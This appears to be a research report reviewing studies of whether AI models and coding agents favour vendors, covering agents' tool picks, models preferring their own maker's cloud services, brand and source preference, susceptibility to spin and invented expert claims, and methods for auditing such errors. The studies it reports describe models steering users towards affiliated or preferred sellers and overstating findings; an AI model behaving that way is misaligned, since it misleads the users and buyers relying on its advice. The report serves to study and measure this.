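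The most common choice overall, however, was to write custom code instead of using an existing product. This made up 12% of the 2,073 clear picks, and 69% of those for feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off. No seller benefits directly from that choice, so these results don't fit a simple bias towards vendors.

Claude Code also didn't always favor established tools. It mentioned Redux, a widely used library for managing an application's data, 23 times but never made it the main recommendation. For email, it chose Resend in 63% of cases and the older SendGrid in 7%. Claude also extracted the picks from the answers, which could have introduced errors.

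Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 16,893 sessions across three agents and 75 repositories. Armature published 5,292 of the sessions. The company sells services that help toolmakers get agents to choose their tools, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool in only 42% of comparable cases. For voice agents, for example, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose an OpenAI service, and Cursor chose Vapi. Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code's rate rose to about 80% for newer kinds of product.

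The test procedure also affected which services the agent chose. Armature had another model play the user, so that the agent could recommend a service before installing it. With this step, the agent began to choose Cloudflare's storage service in sessions where it had previously always used Amazon's.

Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) summarises further figures from the same data. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but agents never chose it, while Stripe made up nine in ten payment picks. An agent can therefore know a brand well without choosing it. Agents often chose Postmark over the email service Mailgun when they read on Mailgun's own page that its free plan kept data for one day. An engineer might reject Mailgun for the same reason.

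Actual projects show more variety than these tests suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 7,888 code changes that agents submitted to software projects and found 3,988 different external packages. But those projects had many different needs, so an agent could still have chosen the same package every time it faced the same need.

### When a model's maker also sells the service

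Some companies sell both a model and services that the model's code can use. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI/Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three models that had no known link to those companies' services. All 13 wrote code for the same 20 scenarios.

If Gemini uses Google's services in 50% of its answers and the unaffiliated models do so in 30%, Gemini's score is the difference, +20 points. Subtracting the unaffiliated models' rate accounts for any general popularity of Google's services, which should affect those models too.

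When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant preference for their own side, up to +18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When working as agents to build a ten-file project, all seven models tested had positive scores, up to +39.2 points for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a negative score to +16.3.

Writing ten files instead of one doesn't fully explain the increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services for 79.0% of the project when it worked as an agent, compared with 43.2% when it wrote all ten files in one response.

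Models also tended to keep using the provider they chose first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of provider use in four later files, even though their tasks didn't depend on that choice. Using one provider can be sensible because it means one account and one bill. But four of the five affiliated models that the researchers could compare stuck to their own company's services 30 to 47 points more than unaffiliated models that had started with the same provider.

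Catal and colleagues don't treat the results as evidence of intent. Google may, for instance, have trained its models on more examples of its own code. The tie is more obvious in a newer product, OpenAI's Dots agent. Amplifying (2026), which publishes research on coding agents, reports that Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps.

### Comparing sources on equal terms

Counting how often models pick a supplier can't show whether they chose it for its name or because its product was better. Song and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by giving 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the live web and chose from the results. The researchers treated the website an item came from, such as Amazon or Booking.com, as its source.

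A separate model, which couldn't see the website's name, checked which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers then compared only items from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. If a user wanted a quiet 24-terabyte disk for under $500, a disk that met both the noise and price limits would be compared only with another that met both.

The researchers showed every list in all its rotations to cancel out the effect of list position. A list of ten results produced ten runs, with each item appearing once in each place. The researchers could then compare an Amazon item in third place with a Walmart item in third place.

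One problem remained. A website may win often because its rivals in the data happen to be ones that models dislike. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a rating β based on whom it beat, much as chess ratings do. For sources A and B, the chances of three outcomes are in these proportions:

only A's item chosen : only B's item chosen : both or neither = e^βA : e^βB : ν × e^((βA + βB)/2)

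The constant ν sets how common ties are. Suppose ν is 2, A has a rating of 0.4, and B is an average source with a rating of 0. The model picks only A's item in 30% of comparisons, only B's in 20%, and both or neither in 50%. A's preference score is the difference between the first two percentages, 10 percentage points.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in all three subjects, and they largely agreed on which. Every model preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

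The researchers then paired items that differed by one requirement and looked at cases where a model picked exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

A preferred source therefore often outweighed a missing requirement. The table doesn't show that the name caused this, because the judge saw only a title and a short extract, and a preferred website's pages may have been better in ways the judge didn't score.

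### Hiding and swapping the source

In one of two further tests that isolated the effect of the name, the researchers hid web addresses and website names from the results and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. For most models, the address alone caused more than 80% of the change.

In the other, they swapped the sources of two matched items and left the titles and text unchanged. In every subject, every model chose the same item more often under the preferred name. In shopping, the difference ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. For hotels it was smaller, from 2.5 to 24 points, and not always statistically significant. Since the item stayed the same, its quality can't explain the difference.

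*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports similar tests on another 12 models, whose preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics but 51% of those for groceries. That looks more like knowledge of what the retailer is good at than loyalty to its brand.

In a news task, telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes made the skew worse. Models did respond to a positive instruction in a separate test with Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

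### Known brands and unsupported claims

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how models choose between products that differ only in brand. They showed GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price and ratings, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

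The models had to name one product, so even a slight preference could decide every trial, and a result of 100% doesn't mean the preference was strong. It may also be reasonable to break a tie in favour of a company known to exist.

The real brands' advantage mostly disappeared once the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials. The researchers estimated that an extra 0.075 stars in the customer rating was enough for the models to choose an invented brand half the time. Smaller tests with USB cables and batteries gave similar results.

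Across a wider set of trials, specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, while brand explained 1.2%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications. Among products with middling specifications, real brands ranked 1.5 out of ten on average and invented brands 5.6, so brand still mattered a great deal when other evidence was unclear.

Claims of scientific or expert backing also changed the models' choices, even though the researchers had made up the evidence. With specifications still identical, an invented brand with such a claim beat the real one in 73% of trials, compared with about 4% without it. The researchers estimate that the claim was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars. When all nine invented brands made similar claims, the real brand again won 94% of trials.

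An unknown seller willing to invent evidence can therefore gain from a model's habits, just as large companies can. Both the known brand and any honest newcomer then lose out. The test gave the models no independent reports from users, so it doesn't show whether practitioner knowledge would have countered the claims.

### How training can turn a source into a shortcut

Song and colleagues also tested one way a source preference could arise. They trained three small models with direct preference optimization, a post-training method that makes the better of two answers more likely. Each example offered two products labelled with invented shop names, and the better answer was always the product that met more of the user's requirements.

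| Share of training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | How often the model later chose that shop when the products were equally good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25–29% |
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |

The models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut because it usually appeared with the better product, even though no example rewarded the name itself. Human raters could therefore make a model prefer a large supplier even if they judged every answer on its merits, as long as that supplier's products were usually better in the examples.

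The same method can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of equal comparisons. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50–52%. But if one supplier is better more often, removing the preference also removes useful evidence for cases where the product page gives little information.

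Models seem to rely on the source most when information is missing. Some agents justified choosing a preferred shop's product, whose price wasn't shown, by saying the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preferred shop's win rate by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested, but it still won 59–94% of the time.

Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap cut the preferred shop's win rate by 7 to 23 points. Filling in the missing facts is safer, because the second statement may be false and using it requires knowing which shop a model disfavours.

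### Rival explanations

Models may choose certain brands because those brands have the most promotional text in the training data. This explanation would bear most directly on this report's question, but none of these studies tests it.

 

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* provides the closest evidence. The researchers counted how often ten training collections mentioned each news outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, and the BBC had a low count but ranked high. This is evidence against the idea that models rank names simply by how often they appear in training data, but the researchers didn't separate promotional text from other text, and news outlets aren't products. A proper test would train the same model with and without one vendor's promotional pages and compare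 the two versions' choices.

Models may also favour brands because they are popular among buyers. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) distinguishes a preference for brands with a large market share from the advantage a brand has simply because the model recognises it.

The audit in *The Popular Get More Popular* runs with web search on and off, which helps show whether a preference comes from training or from retrieved pages.

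Market share alone does not explain the coding results well. According to Zhang and colleagues, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure had 23%. Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the models' cloud-hosting code, but Azure's appeared in only 2%. However, market share measures spending, and large companies that buy Azure may publish little Python code, so Azure could be rare in the code that models learn from despite being popular with buyers.

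Good documentation can also make a tool a sensible choice. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that six models wrote noticeably better code with some libraries than with others that do the same job. A user may be better off with a library that the agent can use correctly, even if an expert would choose another. In that case, the vendor's documentation would influence the choice by helping the agent write correct code.

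Differences in quality probably explain some choices too, but they can't explain all of them. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked models more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. GPT and Gemini strongly favoured American brands and other entities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. If all the models had judged merit alone, and done so accurately, their preferences shouldn't have varied with the developer's country.

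The available designs separate these explanations to different degrees.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting an agent's picks | How concentrated its choices are | Whether popularity, documentation or quality explains them |
| Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated models | Extra preference for the maker's own services | Preferences that all models share |
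| Matching items on requirements | Preference between items that meet the same needs | Quality differences that nobody scored |
| Swapping names on identical content | The effect of the name itself | Where the model learned it, and whether it is a fair guide to quality |
| Training on controlled examples | That a pattern in the data can cause a preference | Whether commercial models learned theirs this way |

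Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell from their counts whether a tool is better or just appears more often in training data. Name-swapping tests, including the one Chen and Koudas ran for AI search, rule out quality as the cause, but they don't measure how much marketing was in a model's training data.

As with disks, a brand preference may be sound. Experienced engineers might also choose Stripe for most payment systems, but none of these experiments gave engineers the same tasks. The title of The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do* suggests that agents and people may agree about at least one hosting company.

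A match between an agent's picks and the market is becoming weaker evidence that practitioners would have picked the same tool on their own, because a tool's popularity now partly reflects what agents have chosen. Vercel said in April 2026 that coding agents started more than 30% of the deployments on its platform, according to Armature.

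## Factual errors that favour the seller in medicine, software and hardware

A coding agent that picks Stripe for payments makes a vendor-aligned error only if it also describes Stripe falsely or too favourably. Showing this requires independent evidence about the product, and medicine has the most. Researchers normally name a clinical trial's primary outcome, the result used to judge whether the trial succeeded, before they have the data, so anyone can check the published conclusion against it.

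### Spin in trial abstracts

Many reports of failed trials make the results sound like good news, which researchers call spin. An abstract may emphasise a secondary result or a subgroup, or describe a statistically non-significant difference as a "trend". *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47–71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

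In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin influences language models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had all missed their primary outcomes. Each abstract also had a version of almost the same length that medical researchers had edited to remove the spin. Both versions hid the treatment names.

One trial compared two breast cancer treatments in 400 women. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the new treatment might have slowed the disease or sped it up slightly. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the other, while the edited abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

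Twenty-two models rated every abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated the benefit 3.38 points higher for the spun versions. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, 300 clinicians each read one version, and those who read a spun one rated the benefit only 0.71 points higher. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the clinicians. The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, so some had probably noticed a problem.

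Clinicians are a high standard to compare the models with. When patients and carers read news stories about late-stage drug trials, spin raised their average rating of the benefit from 4.9 to 7.2. That 2.3-point increase is closer to the models' 3.38 than the clinicians' was, although the texts were different.

The paired abstracts differed in content as well as tone. In the breast cancer example, the editors removed some favourable secondary results and added the death rates, which were 35.4% with the new treatment and 33.5% with the comparator. Part of the models' shift may therefore have been a sensible response to different facts, but the clinicians read the same versions and changed their judgements much less.

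Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average difference fell to 1.99 points. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so there is no human result to compare it with.

### Noticing spin without discounting it

When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even among models that scored above 80%, spin influenced ratings more than it did among clinicians. Pradhan and Goley's tests with impossible statistics found a similar gap in newer models.

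The wording of the prompt made a large difference.

| What the prompt included | Extra benefit points for spun abstracts |
|---|---|
| Only the abstract and the question | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether there was spin | 2.59 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |
| Clinicians, for comparison | 0.71 |

One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Among all the women, doctors found disease in 21.8% with the addition and 19.9% without it, which was not a significant difference. The spun abstract emphasised women with mildly abnormal smear results, for whom the rates were 14.4% and 11.4%. GPT-4o Mini gave the spun version a 7 for benefit and the neutral version a 3. When told to look for spin first, it gave the spun version a 4 and the neutral version a 2. The instruction worked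 less well on the 150 additional abstracts.

Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a reader aged about ten. Three models then gave these summaries benefit scores, which were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The raters were susceptible to spin and no patients took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much such summaries would mislead people.

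This study's results are good evidence that spin can influence a model. But the newest models it tested date from 2024, so the results are a poor estimate of how much spin influences the leading models of late 2026.

### Errors about whether a trial succeeded

It is hard to say exactly when a benefit score of 7 becomes false, because the score is a judgement, but whether a trial met its primary end point has a definite answer. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI models that question about 250 cancer trials, of which 146 had met their primary end point and 104 had not. In one round the models saw only the abstract's conclusions, and in another they saw the title and the whole abstract.

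The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out the number of errors in each direction.

| Model and text | Failed trials called successes (of 104) | Successful trials called failures (of 146) |
|---|---|---|
| o1, conclusions only | 12 | 8 |
| o1, title and abstract | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, conclusions only | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, title and abstract | 5 | 13 |

Given only the conclusions, o1 classified 11.5% of the failed trials as successes and 5.5% of the successful ones as failures, so its errors tended to favour the treatments. Given the whole abstract, it had error rates of 2.9% and 3.4%, and its errors no longer favoured the treatments. GPT-4o made more errors, but when it was given the whole abstract, most of them were against the treatment.

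Koechli and colleagues examined the ten failed trials that o1 misjudged from the conclusions but judged correctly from the full abstract. In six, the conclusions did not mention the primary end point. In two, the conclusions clearly named the better treatment, which was the control, but o1 apparently mistook it for the new one. Those two errors came from missing context rather than spin.

A retrieval system that splits papers into passages may return a paper's conclusions without its results, just as it can return a disk's rating without the footnote that limits it. A model can then report a failed drug as a success, even if it would have read the whole abstract correctly.

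Summaries can also drop the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the original in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 35% of model summaries would.

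When a language model leaves out the limits of a finding, the change often helps the seller. For example, it may shorten "the drug reduced pain in adults under 60 over 12 weeks" to "the drug reduces pain". But a model can overstate a finding of harm in the same way, and the overall figures don't separate overstated benefits from overstated harms.

### Sponsored trials and medical devices

Yun and colleagues blame spin in abstracts on incentives to publish positive findings. These incentives also apply to university researchers, who may have nothing to sell, so looking at who paid for a trial would test commercial influence more directly.

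*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, cites a review of 75 methodological studies in which industry-funded research was 1.34 times as likely as other research to reach a favourable conclusion. At that ratio, if 60 of 100 studies without industry funding favoured a treatment, about 80 of 100 industry-funded ones would. The extra 20 aren't necessarily wrong, since companies may choose to test treatments that already look promising.

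A careful reader would give a sponsored trial's conclusion a little less weight, but there seems to be no published test of whether language models do so. The experiment by Yun and colleagues doesn't test this, because its abstracts omitted authors, journals and registration numbers, which might have identified a sponsor. A suitable test would show models two versions of the same abstract, one naming a drug company as the funder and the other naming a public agency. Often the model would first need to find out who funded the trial, and *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* presents one way to extract industry ties from papers.

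Device research contains a lot of spin that models can repeat. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found spin in nearly all the trial abstracts it reviewed, while *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. The difference is partly due to definitions, because the physiotherapy review also counted abstracts that didn't mention adverse events. Both reviews examined what people wrote, so neither gives an error rate for models that read it.

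### Drug advertising and chatbot answers

Drug companies spent more than $10 billion advertising prescription drugs to American consumers in 2024, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. These advertisements rarely quantify the benefits, and they put the harms in long lists in small print. If models simply copied promotional material, their answers about heavily advertised drugs should resemble these advertisements.

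The little evidence available suggests that language models favour sellers less than web search results do. *Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches for Common Questions* (Tan, Sng and Lee, 2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to 17 questions about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic with the top three Google results for each. On a five-point scale, two obesity specialists gave GPT-4o an average of 3.91 for objectivity and Google's results 3.36. Some of the web pages advertised compounded versions of the drug, or cosmetic treatment for the facial changes that can follow weight loss.

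This is a small study, and the specialists could tell which answers came from the model. They scored objectivity as freedom from bias of any kind, so the 0.55-point difference doesn't measure commercial bias alone. Google's results were also better on new safety questions. GPT-4o answered without a search that there was no direct evidence that Ozempic increases fertility, and the specialists judged this wrong. A patient who relied on that answer might not take precautions against pregnancy. The error favours the seller by playing down a risk, though its likely cause was old training data.

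Dietary supplements are a harder test, because sellers make many health claims that trials don't support. In *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements was effective against six health problems, including cancer and constipation. Two physicians sorted the answers into "effective", "uncertain" and "not effective", and compared them with their own reading of the research.

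GPT-4o called a supplement effective in only 18 of 180 answers and GPT-4 in 20, but their accuracy was 59% and 56%. At least 56 of GPT-4o's 74 wrong answers therefore did not falsely claim that a supplement works. Some of these may still have helped the seller, for example by calling a useless product "uncertain". In 82.5% of all answers, the models used phrases such as "may help", which a buyer could easily take as encouragement.

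An answer can also be accurate but leave out what a patient most needs. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Copilot's and Gemini's statements about cancer pills were mostly correct, but Copilot's answers contained only 61% of the relevant information and Gemini's only 74%. The answers were least complete on the precautions to take.

In *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) looked for direct evidence that health chatbots steer people towards particular companies. They found two studies that examined commercial bias or repeated choice of branded drugs in consumer health answers, including the comparison with Google. Neither showed systematic steering, but the search was not exhaustive and two studies are too few to rule it out.

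They also describe an audit in which AI search gave sound medical advice in its text but linked to illegal online pharmacies, a danger that a check of the text alone would have missed. In *Advertising and large language models*, Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn that advertising could affect medical answers as chatbots begin to carry it, but they present an argument and no measurements. OpenAI, which began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

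General accuracy tests don't settle whether errors favour the seller, because they usually measure how serious an error is and not whom it benefits. In the audit covered by CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, for example, experts graded answers by how problematic they were. The questions were designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so "half the time" is not the error rate for ordinary questions.

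### A database maker's promises

There are well-documented gaps between what software vendors promise and what independent tests find. One concerns MongoDB, a widely used database whose maker advertised "full ACID transactions". A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should behave as a single step, and ACID stands for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, the properties that make this possible.

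In *MongoDB 4.2.6*, Kingsbury (2020) tested whether the database provided snapshot isolation, which guarantees that each transaction reads the data as they stood at one moment. Suppose two bank accounts hold $500 each and someone moves $100 from the first to the second. Another transaction that adds up the balances should find $1,000, whether it reads both before or both after the transfer. If it reads the first account after the transfer and the second before it, it finds $400 and $500, a total of only $900. This fault is called read skew.

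Kingsbury's project, Jepsen, looks for such faults by running many transactions at once while deliberately causing failures, such as network breaks. It then searches the record for combinations of reads and writes that the guarantee rules out. In MongoDB 4.2.6, Kingsbury found read skew, duplicate writes and other violations, even at the strongest settings. With the weaker default settings, transactions could lose data.

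A model that repeated "full ACID transactions" about that version without qualification would be making an error that favours the vendor. But Kingsbury tested a database, not a language model, so his report isn't evidence that models repeat the slogan. They may have learned as much from his report and the discussions it started as from the marketing.

The correct answer has also changed, because MongoDB made a safer write setting the default in version 5.0. *Isolation Level for MongoDB Multi-Document Transactions (Strong Consistency)* (Pachot, 2025) argues that criticisms based on the old Jepsen report are out of date because the company has since fixed the problems. Pachot writes on MongoDB's behalf, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, a model that applied the 2020 findings to a current version without checking could wrongly fault the vendor.

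Vendors sometimes understate what their products can do. Jepsen analysed another database, Datomic Pro, in collaboration with the Brazilian bank Nubank, and found that some of its safety properties appeared stronger than its maker claimed. A model that repeated the documentation would have understated those properties.

### Disks, pumps and other equipment

For hardware, Backblaze and the researchers who analysed disk operators' records counted failed disks, but those counts don't show how often language models give wrong answers about failures. To measure vendor-aligned errors, someone would have to ask models about expected field failures and compare the answers with the counts. For pumps, even the comparison figures would be hard to find.

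The medical results suggest that a model could take an equipment rating without its conditions, as o1 took a conclusion without its results, or apply a finding more broadly than the source did. Cancer abstracts can't show how often this happens with equipment, because trials have registered outcomes and standard statistics, while a pump's datasheet and a technician's notes may not measure the same thing.

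### When practitioners are wrong

Experience goes out of date. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined programming answers that no longer worked or no longer gave good advice. It estimates that 58.4% of these obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted. After someone pointed out that an answer was obsolete, users updated it in only 20.5% of cases.

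Such advice can be dangerous, such as when it recommends an outdated security protocol. An old answer may also have accumulated years of votes and links, while the vendor's current manual has the right instruction on a page few people quote. A model trained on both could favour the old advice for the same reasons it might favour a repeated marketing claim. The study covers the forum itself, so it doesn't show how often models repeat the forum's mistakes.

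MongoDB's advertising, for example, overstated its guarantee of snapshot isolation, but its documentation correctly tells programmers to choose a write setting even for transactions that only read data. Without that setting, a transaction can violate snapshot isolation. Many independent guides wrongly leave out the setting, which seems pointless for a transaction that writes nothing.

Models can repeat mistakes made by professionals as well as by sellers. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes research in which models sometimes passed on false medical claims placed in clinical notes and social media posts. A false statement in a hospital note may be especially persuasive because it looks like a record of what a doctor knew.

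Individual experience is also a poor guide to rare harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a doctor who prescribes it to 200 people has only a 2% chance of seeing a case. The manufacturer receives reports from many doctors, so it is more likely to spot the pattern. Its safety notices are therefore worth following, even though its advertisements deserve suspicion. The absence of a warning is less informative, because a company may be slow to publish one that would hurt sales.

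So the better source depends on the claim. The table below is a judgement based on these cases, not a measured ranking.

| Type of claim | Source usually better placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Manufacturer's drawing or datasheet | The maker sets the dimensions, and a buyer can easily catch a mistake |
| Compatibility | Manufacturer for supported combinations, users for others | The maker designed the interface, but users try combinations it never tested |
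| Performance | Independent testers who publish their settings | A seller can choose the conditions that suit its product |
| Lifetime | Operators of many units over several years | Makers often extrapolate from short tests, though field records may cover only older models |
| Comparison with rivals | Independent testers who ran all the products the same way | Every seller wants to win, and few users have enough experience of each product |
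| Safety | Manuals and official notices for limits and doses, regulators and independent studies for how often harm occurs | The maker knows the design limits and collects reports, but has a reason to play down the risk |

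## How to audit a model for errors that favour vendors

Whether a vendor or a practitioner is the better source depends on the claim, so an audit can't assume that vendors' figures are always wrong and practitioners' always right. The auditor needs questions whose correct answers were settled before the test, and separate counts of the errors that favour vendors and those that favour practitioners.

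### Writing the items

Each test item starts from a claim that has both a vendor's version and independent evidence. Before testing any model, the auditor records the question, the conditions of use, the range of acceptable answers, and the source and its date, because someone who sets the range after reading the answers may shift it unintentionally.

| Question | Seller's version | Reference answer | Error for the seller | Error against the seller |
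|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly failure rate of Seagate's ST24000NM002H in a large data centre, at an average age of one year | 0.35% | 2.6–4.1% | Below 2.6% | Above 4.1% |
| MTTF that Toshiba states for the MG11 | 2.5 million hours | 2.5 million hours | A higher figure | A lower figure |
| Strength of some safety properties of the database Datomic Pro | Weaker than testers found | What Jepsen found | Stronger than Jepsen found | As weak as the documentation stated |
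| How often a drug causes a serious reaction (invented example) | 1 patient in 10,000 | 1 patient in 10,000 | "It doesn't happen" | 1 patient in 100 |

The first range is the 95% interval for Backblaze's 78 failures in 2,361 disk-years. The seller is right in the second row and undersells its product in the third. In the last row, the manufacturer's safety notice is right and doctors who have never seen a case are wrong. The doctors' mistake still favours the seller, because the direction of an error depends on who benefits from it, regardless of who made it first.

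Reference answers also go out of date, so a question about failure rates has to state the period it covers. Backblaze's figure for one 16-terabyte Toshiba drive was out of date within a year.

The choice of products determines how widely an audit's results apply. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about pumps in general should select pumps at random from a catalogue, because results from a collection of famous exaggerations apply only to claims of that kind.

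### Wordings, repeats and search

A single wording is a poor sample of how people ask a question. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, put buyers' questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. They compared pairs of recommended brand lists, dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Repeating a question word for word gave an overlap of 0.50–0.61. Changing "best" to "top", or a question to a request, lowered it to 0.29, and adding a detail such as the buyer's country or company size lowered it to about 0.14. Two five-brand lists would share roughly three or four brands in the first case, two in the second and one in the third. More reasoning effort didn't increase the overlap. Factual answers may vary less than brand lists, but an auditor can't assume they do.

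The verb in a prompt can affect which brand a model names. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 product categories to 102 models. For running shoes, the most common answer was Nike when he told the models to name a brand, but Brooks when he asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The most common brand changed between these wordings in 26 of the 42 categories. An audit should therefore word its questions as people really ask them and include some that describe the user's situation, as Rienecker and colleagues did by writing questions for varied personas.

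The number of repeats should come from a small pilot. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, compares how much answers vary between questions with how much they vary between repeats of one question. With n repeats, the reliability of the measurement is

G = between-question variance / (between-question variance + repeat variance / n)

To reach a reliability of 0.80, an audit needs n = 4 × repeat variance / between-question variance, where n is the number of runs per question. In a study of 250 questions about brands, the repeat variance was 0.080 and the between-question variance was 0.414, which gives n = 0.8, so one run was enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs, and its 95% interval of 0 to 0.52 was too wide to determine how many runs to use.

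A conclusion about a single product requires more repeats. Żatuchin simulated asking one model one question under two conditions. Five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15–19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

Adding new questions usually makes an overall score more precise than repeating the existing ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Collecting a second answer to each question cuts the score's variance by a third, and unlimited repeats would cut it by at most two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, doing so triples the variance that repeats can't remove. It also changes the model's behaviour, so the audit no longer tests the model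 as people use it.

The auditor runs every item both with search off and with search on, and has to check whether the model searched when it could. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of the calls that allowed it and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 had search available for all 42 of Parikh's categories and never used it.

With 400 items, three wordings, five runs and two search settings, the audit requires 12,000 answers from each model. Running each item once and using the variations below only on a random subset would reduce that number.

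### Changing one thing at a time

*The Popular Get More Popular* tests how changing only the names on one product page affects its rank. Four models each ranked five product pages for a buyer's question. The test page was the one that ranked closest to the middle in a trial run, so it could move in either direction. The study replaced every brand, product name, code and web address on that page with a placeholder, filled the placeholders with real or invented names, and showed the five pages in ten balanced orders. The page's average rank was 3.21 under its own names and 3.65 under invented ones. Of that 0.44-place drop, inventing the product name accounted for 0.14 and inventing the brand for 0.30.

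Removing the names from a page doesn't always stop a model from recognising the product. When the researchers removed the names and asked the models to guess whose page they were reading, the models identified the brand in 38% of cases. An auditor can run the same check and analyse the recognised items separately.

An invented brand is also an unusual control because nobody has heard of it. The page ranked 0.19 places higher under a little-known real brand than under an invented one, but no higher under a famous brand than under the little-known one. An auditor who compared only famous and invented names might conclude that the model favours big companies, when it may only be ranking unknown ones lower.

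For factual questions, the useful changes are these.

| What the auditor changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in errors suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Real, masked or invented brand | Claim, figures and conditions | The name affects the answer |
| "According to the manufacturer" or "according to an operator" | The wording of the claim | Source preference |
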